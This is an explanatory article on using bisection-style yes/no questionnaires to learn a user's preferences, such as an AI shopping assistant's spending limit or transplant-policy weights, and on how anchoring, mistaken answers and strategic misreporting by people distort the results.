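# Anchoring and strategic answers in iterative questionnaires about AI behaviour

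## How a series of yes/no questions finds a threshold

An iterative questionnaire is a series of yes/no questions in which each question depends on the earlier answers. Survey researchers have used such questionnaires since the 1970s to find out what people would pay for cleaner air or a day's fishing. An AI system can use one to learn how a person wants it to behave, for instance how much risk to take with their savings. The aim is to find a threshold, the value at which the person's answer changes from yes to no.

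Anchoring and strategic misreporting can both distort the result. In anchoring, answers drift towards a value mentioned in an earlier question. In strategic misreporting, people give a false answer because they expect it to get them something better. Much of the evidence on both comes from economic experiments and surveys of willingness to pay (the most a person would pay for something), not from questionnaires about AI.

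In an invented example, a shopping assistant has to learn how much it may spend without asking its user first, on a scale from 0 to 100 dollars. The user's true limit is 40 dollars. Real products are close to this. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool that OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase for now, but according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI expects users eventually to set spending limits and approve purchases in advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes a similar plan from June 2026, in which users set spending caps and approval thresholds.

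The invented assistant asks yes/no questions instead. It chooses them by bisection, so each question names the midpoint of the range that the earlier answers leave open. It first asks whether it may spend 50 dollars without checking with the user. The user says no, so the limit lies between 0 and 50. The user then says yes at 25, yes at 37.50 and no at 43.75, which leaves 37.50 to 43.75. After a no at 40.63, a yes at 39.06 and a yes at 39.84, the limit must lie between 39.84 and 40.63. The assistant takes the midpoint, 40.23, as its estimate, which is 23 cents off.

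Each answer halves the range, so after k answers its width is 100/2^k dollars. That is 78 cents after seven answers and about 10 cents after ten. An assistant that started at one dollar and went up a dollar at a time would need 41 questions to get within a dollar of the same limit. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) restates the standard result that bisection is the best possible scheme if every answer is right. Seven yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^7 = 128 cases, and bisection reaches that maximum.

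### Why not just ask for the number?

Asking seven yes/no questions can help because people find it hard to answer "What is your limit?" directly. *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (Bateman, Langford and colleagues, 1995) analysed nearly 3,000 interviews about the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland at risk of flooding from the sea. Interviewers asked some people how much extra tax they would pay to protect it, and asked others whether they would pay a given amount, between £1 and £500. People seemed much less uncertain with the yes/no version. Several of those who gave the highest answers to the open question named more than they spent in a year on all recreation and environmental causes together, in some cases five times as much. Income and the other useful predictors explained only about 5% of the variation in the open answers. However, the researchers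 could not rule out that the amounts named in the yes/no version had influenced the replies.

Experiments with gambles also support this. *Comparison of Bisection-Based and Adaptive Psychophysical Methods for Eliciting Indifference Points* (Chang, 2025) cites earlier findings that people asked to state the amount at which two options are equally good tend to set it too high, and that choices between options are more reliable. In AI research, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) starts from a similar difficulty. Software that makes decisions for a user needs to know how much the user values each outcome, which users find very hard to assess.

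A single yes/no answer gives little information about a person's threshold. Surveys make up for this by asking many people. An expert panel that advised the US government on valuing oil-spill damage preferred the single yes/no question, and wanted at least 1,000 respondents for it. An assistant with one user can't average over many people, so it has to ask the same person again at another value.

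This format is older than AI assistants. Bateman and colleagues credit it to work by Randall and others in 1974 in contingent valuation, the branch of survey research that asks what people would pay for goods without a market price. In these "bidding games" the interviewer named an amount, raised it after a yes and lowered it after a no. Early games moved in steps of 25 cents or a dollar, and researchers worried that people whose figure lay far from the start would lose patience and stop. Samples (1985), in *A Note on the Existence of Starting Point Bias*, asked Hawaiian sport fishermen at most five questions. A no at $800 led to $400, then to $200 or $600, and so on, which is essentially bisection. Experimental economists adopted bisection explicitly after Abdellaoui used it in 2000 to study how people weigh probabilities. More elaborate adaptive experiments remained rare in economics, as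 Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) noted in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, even though the statistical idea dates from 1950.

### What one wrong answer does

Now suppose the user is distracted and says yes at 50. The open range becomes 50 to 100. The assistant asks about 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on down to 50.78, and the user, now paying attention, truthfully says no every time. The estimate ends at 50.39. Another twenty questions would bring it closer to 50 but never below, so it can't reach the user's true threshold of 40.

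The mistake can't be detected from the answers, because a user whose limit was 50.39 would have given the same ones. Every question after the first lies above 50, so no later answer can contradict the false yes. Earlier mistakes can cause larger errors, because the final error cannot exceed the width of the range still open when the mistake occurred. A false yes at the fourth question, at 43.75, would leave the estimate just above 43.75, an error of about four dollars.

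Chapman and colleagues make this objection to all "partitioning" methods, their name for procedures that discard part of the range after each answer. Chang reports three experiments with gambles in which participants' values had to come out in a certain order if their choices were consistent. The values were out of order for 3 of 75, 10 of 122 and 14 of 87 participants. These experiments used chains of many measurements, so the figures don't give the error rate for a single answer, but they do show that a method that needs every answer to be right will fail for some people.

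The remedy is to treat each answer as only probably right. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) sets out the standard version. The assistant keeps a probability for every possible limit, starting with all limits between 0 and 100 equally probable. It always asks about the median, the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose it assumes that an answer is right with probability p = 0.8. After a yes, it multiplies the probability of every limit above the median asked about by 2p = 1.6 and of every limit below by 2(1 − p) = 0.4. After a no, it does the reverse. With p = 1, the factors would be 2 and 0, and the procedure would be plain bisection.

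After the false yes at 50, limits below 50 still hold 20% of the probability. Two truthful noes are enough to bring the median back under 50:

| Question | Plain, all answers true | Plain, false yes at 50 | Probabilistic, false yes at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50: no | 50: yes | 50: yes |
| 2 | 25: yes | 75: no | 68.8: no |
| 3 | 37.5: yes | 62.5: no | 57.0: no |
| 4 | 43.8: no | 56.3: no | 48.8: no |
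| 5 | 40.6: no | 53.1: no | 30.5: yes |
| 6 | 39.1: yes | 51.6: no | 42.0: no |
| 7 | 39.8: yes | 50.8: no | 34.8: yes |
| Estimate | 40.2 | 50.4 | 39.3 |

An assistant that allows for lies and slips needs more questions before it can be confident. If the user makes no mistakes, the probabilistic version ends at 40.4, about as good as plain bisection. But it still gives a probability of about 41% to limits below 37.4 or above 43.0, whereas plain bisection would have narrowed the limit to a range of 78 cents. The obvious alternative, asking every question several times and taking the majority answer, did significantly worse in work that *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* cites.

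The assumption of a fixed error rate is also doubtful. Hardly anyone with a limit of 40 says yes to 95 by accident, but at 41 the answer may be close to a coin toss. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) likewise allows that wrong answers may become more frequent near the threshold. Frazier and colleagues repeat the question at one value until one answer is clearly ahead. The number of repetitions grows without limit as the value approaches the threshold, and the method requires each repetition to be independent of the last. A noisy instrument can meet that requirement, but a person remembers having just said yes at 41, so their repeated answers are unlikely to be independent.

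Chapman and colleagues' procedure, DOSE, assumes that people often make mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value and rarely when they are far apart, and it estimates from the answers how consistent each person is. They tested it on the recorded choices of 120 laboratory participants, who had each answered 140 questions about gambles. Twenty questions picked by DOSE gave estimates about 12% away from those based on all 140, compared with 21–22% for twenty questions in random order. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method was about twice as accurate as established ones in simulations. Its estimates were also more stable over time in a paid survey of 2,000 Americans. But the established methods in the 2018 simulations were price lists and menus of lotteries,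 so the factor of two is not the gain over bisection.

In Chang's simulations, bisection was efficient when there were few questions and the simulated participants answered fairly consistently. When choices were more random, it did worse than a method whose steps shrink only when the answers change direction, so that a run of noes can bring the estimate all the way back after a false yes. Bisection could also give a wrong result without any mistaken answers if the starting range was badly chosen. For example, it can't find a user's limit of 130 dollars on a scale that stops at 100.

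### What the method takes for granted

All of this assumes that the threshold exists before the questions begin, that the questions do not move it, and that the answers are truthful. Probabilistic bisection relaxes the last assumption slightly, because it tolerates errors that are independent of one another.

The user in the example has a limit of exactly 40, but a real user may never have thought about it, or may feel comfortable with 30 on one day and 50 on another. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes noise in the response, which enters after a person has worked out what they prefer, from noise in the preference itself. In its tests on moral dilemmas, which modelled both kinds, Bayesian question choice beat random questions when the noise was in the response. In most cases it gave no similar advantage when the preference itself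 varied, so choosing questions carefully probably can't help much when a user has no fixed limit.

There is some evidence that people's answers wobble in this way. In one of the gambling experiments that Chang discusses, the researchers measured the same value twice. The two results differed by at least 500 for at least a quarter of the participants, in a design built around a gain of 2,000. Part of that difference may come from the slider participants used to give their final answer.

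Anchoring violates the assumption that the questions don't change the threshold. If a user whose limit is 40 is first asked about 50 and gives that number a weight of 0.3, they will then regard 43 as their limit (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50). In Samples' survey, fishermen whose bidding began at $800 were willing to pay an average of $90 a day in fuel tax, compared with $9 for those whose bidding began at $1. Much of the gap came from people whose final figure was the starting value.

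Bisection assumes that users answer truthfully, but they may misreport strategically. A user who suspects that the assistant will treat any limit loosely might answer as if their limit were 30, and bisection will then find 30 instead of their true limit.

Probabilistic bisection does not help when a user's limit has moved to 43, or when the user has decided to act as if it were 30. It recovered from the false yes at 50 because later answers contradicted that answer. In these two cases the user's answers are all consistent with one another, so more questions only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. DOSE, which rates people by how consistent their choices are, could well rate such a user highly.

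## How AI systems learn preferences from such questionnaires

A spending limit is a single number, but an AI system that acts for someone usually has to learn several, such as how much the person values speed, how bad a mistake would be for them and how they weigh one against the other. Bisecting separately for each number would take too many questions, so researchers have looked for ways to ask fewer or better ones. Four methods, dating from 2009 to October 2026, cover most of these approaches.

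### Asking only about the rewards that matter

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) describes the oldest of the four. Its system moves between states and takes an action in each. For a shopping assistant, a state might be "the printer is low on ink and the shop has a sale", and an action might be to buy ink. The reward r(s, a) is a number that measures how much the user values action a in state s. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

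The system scores a policy by adding up its expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Let f(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way. The policy's value is then the sum of f(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs of states and actions, or r·f for short.

The system begins with a lower and an upper bound for each reward r(s, a). A bound query has the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" A yes raises the lower bound to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b.

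Meanwhile the system needs a policy that does reasonably well whatever the exact rewards turn out to be. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a policy f is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true rewards r, or max(r·g) − r·f, where g ranges over all policies. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any rewards within the bounds. The smallest maximum regret of any policy is called the minimax regret.

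Suppose the shopping assistant can either buy at once or ask first. Asking first is worth 5 to the user, and buying at once is worth somewhere between 2 and 10. If the assistant buys, it could do up to 3 worse than asking, because buying may be worth only 2. If it asks, it could do up to 5 worse than buying, because buying may be worth 10. It therefore buys, to keep the largest possible loss as small as it can (leaving aside policies that choose at random). Under a more cautious rule that compares only the worst possible values, it would ask first, since 5 is more than 2.

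Now the assistant asks a bound query at the midpoint, 6. If the user says yes, buying is the better choice at every remaining value, so the maximum regret is zero and the assistant can stop, even though the reward could still be anything from 6 to 10. If the user says no, the range is 2 to 6, and the assistant switches to asking first, which now has a maximum regret of 1.

When there are many rewards, the system also has to choose which one to ask about, and Regan and Boutilier tried two rules for this. The simple rule picks the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. The more elaborate rule multiplies each gap by f(s, a), either for the current policy or for the rival policy that could beat it by the most, and picks the largest product. This rule skips any reward that neither policy collects, because that reward can't affect the regret. Both rules then ask about the midpoint of the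 chosen gap, so for any one reward the method is bisection.

Simulated users gave all the answers in the tests. On 20 random problems with 50 rewards each, the elaborate rule found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. It left most of the rewards vague, with their combined range still at 67.8% of its original width. The simple rule narrowed that range to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. On a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs, the elaborate rule used questions about only 12% of the pairs and brought regret almost to zero within 200 questions.

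The method takes every answer as exact, though, so it is as vulnerable to a false yes as plain bisection.

The question "Is the reward at least 6?" also means little to most people. Regan and Boutilier suggest turning it into a standard gamble, a device from decision analysis. If 0 is the worst outcome and 10 is the best, the system can ask whether the user would rather have the outcome in question for certain than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

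Questions about gambles can also set an AI agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an investment agent asks its user to choose between a sure gain of 500 dollars and a coin toss for 1,000 dollars or nothing, then varies the sure amount by bisection to find where the user is indifferent. A user who is indifferent at 400 dollars would give up 100 dollars of expected gain to avoid the coin toss. If the agent models the value of a gain of x dollars to this user as x^a, then 400^a must be half of 1,000^a, which gives a ≈ 0.76. The agent can then rank investments by the expected value of x^0.76.

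Anchoring would affect every investment the agent makes. If the user gives the starting value of 500 a weight of 0.3, the threshold rises to 430 and *a* to about 0.82, so the agent would take more risk than its user wants.

### Weighing missed cancers against false alarms

A program that screens patients for cancer can miss cancers or raise false alarms, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposes finding the balance a doctor wants by showing the doctor two such programs at a time and asking which is better. The paper calls this metric elicitation because it produces a metric, a formula for scoring programs.

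In the simplest case the score is a × TN + (1 − a) × TP. TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the program labels high risk. TN is the share who are healthy and whom it labels low risk. A missed cancer lowers TP and a false alarm lowers TN, so a missed cancer counts (1 − a)/a times as much as a false alarm, or seven times as much when a = 0.125.

The programs estimate each patient's probability of cancer and label everyone above some cut-off as high risk. For a patient with probability p, the label "high risk" adds (1 − a)p to the expected score, and "low risk" adds a(1 − p). "High risk" therefore adds more exactly when p is greater than a. This makes a the best cut-off for a doctor with weight a, so we can find the weight by finding the doctor's preferred cut-off.

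The algorithm finds a doctor's favourite cut-off by comparing neighbours among five evenly spaced cut-offs, beginning with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This works because the score rises up to the favourite and falls beyond it. If the doctor prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, the favourite lies between 0 and 0.5. If the doctor prefers 0.5 to both 0.25 and 0.75, the favourite lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Either way, half of the range drops out, and the next round divides the rest in the same way. Plain bisection doesn't quite work, because a doctor who prefers 0.5 to 0.25 might have a favourite above 0.5 or between the two.

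Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this on ten people aged 25 to 28, none of whom reported working in healthcare. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, gives a fuller account of the same study. Participants saw flow charts and bar charts of two programs' results for 100 patients, and chose the program they would want their doctor to use. The search stopped once the range was 0.05 wide or less. Starting from a width of 1, this takes five rounds of at most three comparisons each, or at most 15 questions.

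For six participants, the search ended at a weight between 0.125 and 0.141, meaning they treated a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. Two ended at 0.031, or 31 times as bad, and the other two at about twice as bad. The researchers then asked each person 15 more questions about randomly chosen pairs, without saying the search was over. The learned metric matched 73% to 100% of each person's answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten.

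These figures are hard to judge because the study had no baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Most participants said in interviews that they preferred the program that missed fewer cancers, so a rule that always predicted this choice might also have matched many of the answers.

The interviews support asking for comparisons. Every participant knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They also seemed to take longer when two programs were nearly equal, although nobody timed them. Hiranandani took this as support for assuming that errors are most common on close pairs.

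### Letting a language model write the questions

Bound queries and metric elicitation require someone to decide in advance what form a preference takes, either a list of rewards or a formula with one unknown weight. A language model can elicit preferences without a form fixed in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, interview people about what they wanted.

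GPT-4 received the conversation so far, a description of the task, and an instruction to write a question that was informative but easy to answer. In one variant it wrote only yes/no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" In another it wrote examples for the user to judge, and in a third it wrote open-ended questions. The method did not calculate which question would be most informative.

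The researchers gave GPT-4 the resulting transcript together with a new case and asked for the probability that the user would say yes. An answer of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the user said yes and 0.2 if the user said no. They tracked how far the average score improved during five minutes of questioning, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that caught up at the end.

They tested this on 388 people, who each used one method on one task. GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 news articles a person would like, in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. Open questions led to better predictions than users' own prompts for the articles and email addresses, and to about equally good ones for the bread.

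The evidence for the yes/no variant is more mixed. People generally found yes/no questions less demanding than writing a prompt, but on the email task, only made-up examples gave a statistically significant improvement over asking nothing. With 20 to 30 people per method and task, a modest effect could easily go undetected, so yes/no questions may still help there.

The model chooses the numbers, which matters when a questionnaire is used to find a threshold. An interviewer model asking how long an email address may be could start with 30 characters for one user and 200 for another. No person has to choose the starting value, and the one the model used may go unnoticed.

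### Weighing six goals for heart transplants

The newest of the four methods returns to explicit weights. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (October 2026) asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared the results of two whole systems, rather than choosing which of two patients should get an organ, as in earlier studies. The results covered six goals: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, transplants for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance a heart travels. In one example, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for people from poor communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close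 to call".

The method assumes that each person has six weights, one for each goal, that add up to 1. The value of an outcome is the sum of the results on each goal multiplied by their weights. In its first phase, the algorithm keeps track of all the weightings that fit the answers so far. It finds a central point in this set and constructs two outcomes that would be equally good for a person with the central weights. The two outcomes differ in the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. Either answer removes part of the set on one side of the centre, which is bisection applied to several numbers at once.

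The cuts remove many possible weightings at first but can stall when the remaining set is small, and nobody can say in advance how many questions they will take. After at most 30 questions, the algorithm therefore moves to a second phase. It covers the possible weightings with a fine grid of millions of candidates and drops those that the earlier answers rule out. It then draws a small random sample and has the person sort it through A/B comparisons. The algorithm uses the resulting order to remove many other candidates that can't be the best, then draws a new sample. It repeats this until few enough are left for the person to compare directly.

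Each candidate can serve both as a set of weights and as an outcome to show on the screen. If all outcome vectors have the same length, a person's favourite is the one that points in the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. For example, someone who cares only about life years will prefer the outcome that puts everything into life years.

If every answer is exact, the two-phase algorithm's final weights are within 0.05 of the true ones, measured as the distance between vectors of length 1. In simulations, a method based on binary search needed about as many questions as the two-phase algorithm. With noisy answers, the two-phase algorithm had 30% less error.

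The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The researchers left out another 22 who gave up after about eight questions on average. The finishers were an unusual group, as more than half had doctorates. Each finisher then answered ten extra questions on random pairs, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers.

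The researchers also tested whether language models could predict answers better than the plain weights for the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in words. The models were given those explanations and all the earlier answers. The best model, gpt-6-luna, predicted 79.2% of the extra answers, while the plain weights predicted 82.3%. With 13 people and ten questions each, that is a difference of four answers, too few to conclude much about language models in general, but the explanations gave no reason to think the simple formula was wrong.

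Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights. Life years had the highest average weight at 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28, and travel distance had the lowest at 0.04. The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility and tested it in a simulation based on real donors and patients from April to December 2019. It reached 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect knowledge of the future could have achieved at most. The current US policy reached 66%.

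The gap between 66% and 95% is limited evidence that the questionnaire worked. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain, and ignores the other five goals, reached 92%, so most of the improvement is available without asking anyone about trade-offs. All these percentages are also measured against the elicited weights. If anchoring or untruthful answers had distorted the weights, the new policy could still have scored 95% on the distorted goal.

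Almost half of those who began the transplant questionnaire didn't finish it. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, account for the risk of getting no answer when choosing a question. They start from expected information gain, a standard measure of how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty. For a yes/no question with reliable answers, it is highest when yes and no are equally probable, which leads back to bisection. They multiply this gain by the probability that people will answer, which they estimate from the questions answered and skipped so far. A question that yields 1 bit of information but gets an answer only half the time scores 0.5. It ranks below an easier question that yields 0.6 bits and gets an answer 90% of the time, which scores 0.54.

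Their method estimates what share of a group would choose each option, not what one person wants, and they have tried it only in simulations. It also assumes that preferences stay the same throughout, and therefore that no anchoring occurs.

### Where the questions start and who gains from a false answer

None of the four methods randomises the starting value to measure its effect, and none of the studies tested for strategic misreporting.

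| Method | First question | Could a false answer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound queries | Fixed by the starting bounds | Yes, if the questions stop early or several people share the system |
| Metric elicitation | Fixed: cut-offs of 0 and 0.25 | Not in the study; possibly where doctors share a program |
| Questions by GPT-4 | Left to the model | Not in the study; little reason to with a purely personal system |
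| Heart transplants | Fixed: built around equal weights | Yes, if the averaged weights set real policy |

When a questionnaire starts every participant at the same point, anchoring biases the results towards that point. In the transplant study, people who stuck too closely to the first comparisons would end up with weights that are too equal. The average weights are far from equal, but the true ones could be even further apart. Researchers could test for anchoring by randomly assigning half of the participants to start from weights that favour life years and the other half to start from weights that favour survival on the waiting list.

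The agreement figures can't reveal anchoring either. In both this study and the cancer study, the extra questions came straight after the others. A person whose preferences had shifted during the first part would probably answer the second part in line with the new ones, so the agreement would look just as good.

Li and colleagues came closer to a test. For each article, loaf of bread and email address, they compared the share of people who said yes after GPT-4 questioned them with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. The two shares were generally similar, so being questioned didn't push people towards yes or no overall. But this comparison pools everyone, whatever question GPT-4 asked first. If a low first number pulled some people's answers down and a high one pulled others' up, the effects could cancel out.

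Another option is to let the user name the first value. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this for decisions such as planning radiotherapy. A clinician might begin with a target of more than 95% tumour coverage and a strict minimum of 90%. The system shows a few treatment plans that fit, the clinician changes one of the bounds, and the system shows new plans.

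This removes the system's starting value, although the plans it shows can still influence the clinician. The clinician also has to state numbers directly again, which is difficult. Chen and colleagues allow for imprecise numbers by treating each stated bound as a noisy reading of one fixed ideal. As a result, the system cannot distinguish a clinician who is imprecise from one who changes their mind for good reasons after seeing what is possible.

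People answering bound queries for their own assistant sometimes have a reason to lie. Suppose that in the shopping example, buying at once is really worth 5.5 to the user and asking first is worth 5. The truthful answer to "Is buying at once worth at least 6?" is no. If the questions end there, the assistant will ask first, and the user gets 5. By falsely saying yes, the user gets an assistant that buys at once, which is worth 5.5. This incentive arises because the assistant stops early to save questions. It disappears if the assistant keeps asking until its maximum regret is zero, because its policy is then the best one for the true rewards and no lie can improve on it.

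The incentive to exaggerate is more obvious when several people share a system. A participant in the transplant study who exaggerated a weight from 0.5 to 1 would raise a simple average of 26 people by about 0.02. The participants had little reason to do this, since their answers didn't decide who gets a heart. But US heart allocation is under review, and a hospital whose answers helped set the new rules might well overstate the importance of goals that favour its own patients. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that the average could be replaced by a strategy-proof rule, under which nobody can gain by answering falsely, but they did not try one.

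## Anchoring on the starting value

Since the late 1970s, economists who run bidding games have varied the first number to see whether it changes people's final answers. It often does. They call this starting-point bias, which is a form of anchoring. Because of it, two people who want the same thing can end up with different thresholds.

### The formula

Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, set out the standard model. Other researchers had noticed that people's first answers implied a different spread of willingness to pay from their answers to follow-up questions, and anchoring was a possible explanation. In the model, a person with threshold W hears a first question at the value B and answers it truthfully. After that they replace W with a mixture of the two numbers:

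W* = (1 − γ)W + γB

The anchoring weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person ignores the starting value, and at 1 they adopt it as their own threshold.

In the shopping assistant example, the user's true limit is 40 dollars and γ = 0.3. If the first question is about 70 dollars, the user truthfully says no and from then on answers as if the limit were 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49. If the first question is about 10 dollars, the user truthfully says yes and then answers as if the limit were 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31. Bisection therefore finds 49 or 31, depending on the first question. The gap of 18 dollars is γ times the distance between the two starting values, 0.3 × 60, and would be the same for any true limit between them.

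The revised threshold always lies between W and B, so it stays on the same side of B as the true threshold. The first answer therefore remains correct, and the later answers never contradict it.

The formula also moves users' final answers closer together. Users with limits of $40 and $60 who both start at $70 end at $49 and $63, so a $20 difference shrinks to $14. A company that starts everyone at the same value would underestimate how much its users differ.

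*A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data* (van Soest and Hurd, 2004) reports that Herriges and Shogren estimated γ at 0.36 from a survey about water quality. The standard error was 0.14, so values from about 0.1 to 0.6 fit the data.

Bhattacharya and Isen (2008), in *On Inferring Demand for Health Care in the Presence of Anchoring*, prefer a version that averages logarithms: ln W* = (1 − γ) ln W + γ ln B. They prefer it because the original can give absurd results when researchers use it to calculate the true threshold from the final answer. With γ = 0.3, someone who starts at 70 dollars and ends at 10 would have a true willingness to pay of minus 16 dollars. In the running example, the logarithmic version gives 47.3 and 26.4 instead of 49 and 31. The two versions differ most for very low starts. A first question at one dollar gives 28.3 under the original and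 13.2 under the logarithmic version.

### If every question pulls

The user hears six more numbers after the first, and it isn't obvious why 35 or 52.50 should have no pull of their own. Suppose they do, with the same weight of 0.3 each time. After every question, the user's current limit moves 30% of the way towards the value just mentioned:

| Question | Start at 70 | Limit afterwards | Start at 10 | Limit afterwards |
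|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70: no | 49.0 | 10: yes | 31.0 |
| 2 | 35: yes | 44.8 | 55: no | 38.2 |
| 3 | 52.5: no | 47.1 | 32.5: yes | 36.5 |
| 4 | 43.8: yes | 46.1 | 43.8: no | 38.7 |
| 5 | 48.1: no | 46.7 | 38.1: yes | 38.5 |
| 6 | 45.9: yes | 46.5 | 40.9: no | 39.2 |
| 7 | 47.0: no | 46.6 | 39.5: no | 39.3 |

The two runs now end near $47 and $39, less than $8 apart. The second question's amount is on the other side of the user's limit from the first, so it moves the limit back toward its original value. The limit doesn't return all the way because the later questions close in on the shifted limit, and an amount close to the limit hardly moves it. The fourth question happens to be about $43.75 in both runs, and the same user says yes in one and no in the other.

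Which version is right matters in practice. With a first question at 50, the user ends at 43 if only the first number influences the answers, but at about 39.50, almost the true limit, if every number does.

Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, tested this in an online survey in Spain. Respondents chose between their present life and one with perfect health but less money to spend. The first question set the cut in spending at 12.5%, 25% or 50%, assigned at random. The second used a larger cut for respondents who had accepted the first and a smaller one for those who had refused. Respondents then named the lowest level of spending at which they would still prefer perfect health, which gives the largest cut they would accept.

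The effect of the second number is hard to isolate. People who would give up a lot for their health tend to accept the first offer and so see a larger second one, so the second number and the final answer would be correlated even without anchoring. Burone and Leitner corrected for this statistically, using instrumental variables, and found that the second number had a smaller effect than the first and that its effect couldn't be distinguished from zero. The first number had a weight of 0.42 in that analysis and 0.30 in one that left the second number out. These results favour the original formula, but they are also consistent with a modest effect of the second number, and results from two questions can't show what happens over seven.

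### Why a number would pull

The best-known explanation is that people start from the number they have heard, move away from it and stop too soon. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, describe Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, in which people had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably people multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards.

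A vague spending limit could work the same way. Suppose any limit between 31 and 49 dollars would feel about right to the user. They would stop at 49 if they started at 70 and worked down, because 49 is the first figure that feels right, and at 31 if they started at 10 and worked up.

Alternatively, people may take the number as a hint about what is reasonable. Boyle, Bishop and Welsh (1984), in *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games*, think this is the general cause, because people in these surveys have to price things they have never bought, in an unfamiliar format. Anchoring could then be rational. Suppose a user's uncertainty about their own limit has variance s², and they treat the number as a noisy reading of the right limit, with variance t². If both follow normal distributions, the user's best estimate under Bayes' rule is exactly the mixture in the formula, with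 γ = s²/(s² + t²), so users should give the number more weight the less sure they are of their limit.

Some evidence supports that prediction. Van Soest and Hurd cite earlier work in which anchoring was stronger when people were less certain. In the Spanish survey, the high starting value had less effect on people with a university education and on people who could clearly imagine the situation. Bhattacharya and Isen, who surveyed Stanford students about fees at the campus health centre, suspect that experience with a good protects against anchoring. They base this on a lower anchoring weight among white students, since white Americans tend to use more health care. But students who had been to the centre more than once showed no sign of anchoring less, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

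Estimates also shift toward numbers that carry no information, so hints can't be the whole explanation. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment in which people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number. They then said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that number, and estimated how many it listed. The estimates were strongly correlated with the digits.

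Rowe, d'Arge and Brookshire suggested fatigue as a further cause in 1980, as Samples recounts. People who lose patience with a long game stop at a figure too close to the start. Boyle and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because a bored player can name their maximum, and in their experience most do. Fatigue is an even weaker explanation for anchoring in bisection, because bisection needs about as many questions to reach 40 from a starting value of 70 as from 50.

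### Anchoring or just saying yes?

Yea-saying, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question, can look like anchoring because it can also make a higher starting value produce a higher result. In a group of users who all have a limit of 40, one in ten might say yes to any first question out of habit but answer truthfully afterwards. If the first question is about 70, the false yes rules out everything lower, so these users end at about 70 and the group's average is 43. If the first question is about 10, yes is the right answer anyway and the average is 40.

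The low start distinguishes anchoring from yea-saying. Anchoring pulls the result below the true threshold, to 31 in the example, whereas yea-saying never does. Yea-saying also distorts answers most at high values, where most people should say no, and it affects the first answer, which the Herriges–Shogren formula leaves unchanged.

Van Soest and Hurd looked for this pattern in a 1995 survey of Americans over 70, which asked a factual question about how much the household had spent in the past month. Some people went straight to yes/no questions of the form "Would the amount be $500 or more?", with the first value randomly set at $500, $1,000, $2,000 or $5,000. The starting value made a large difference to their final answers. Of those who started at $500, 14% ended up at $2,000 or more, compared with 35% of those who started at $5,000.

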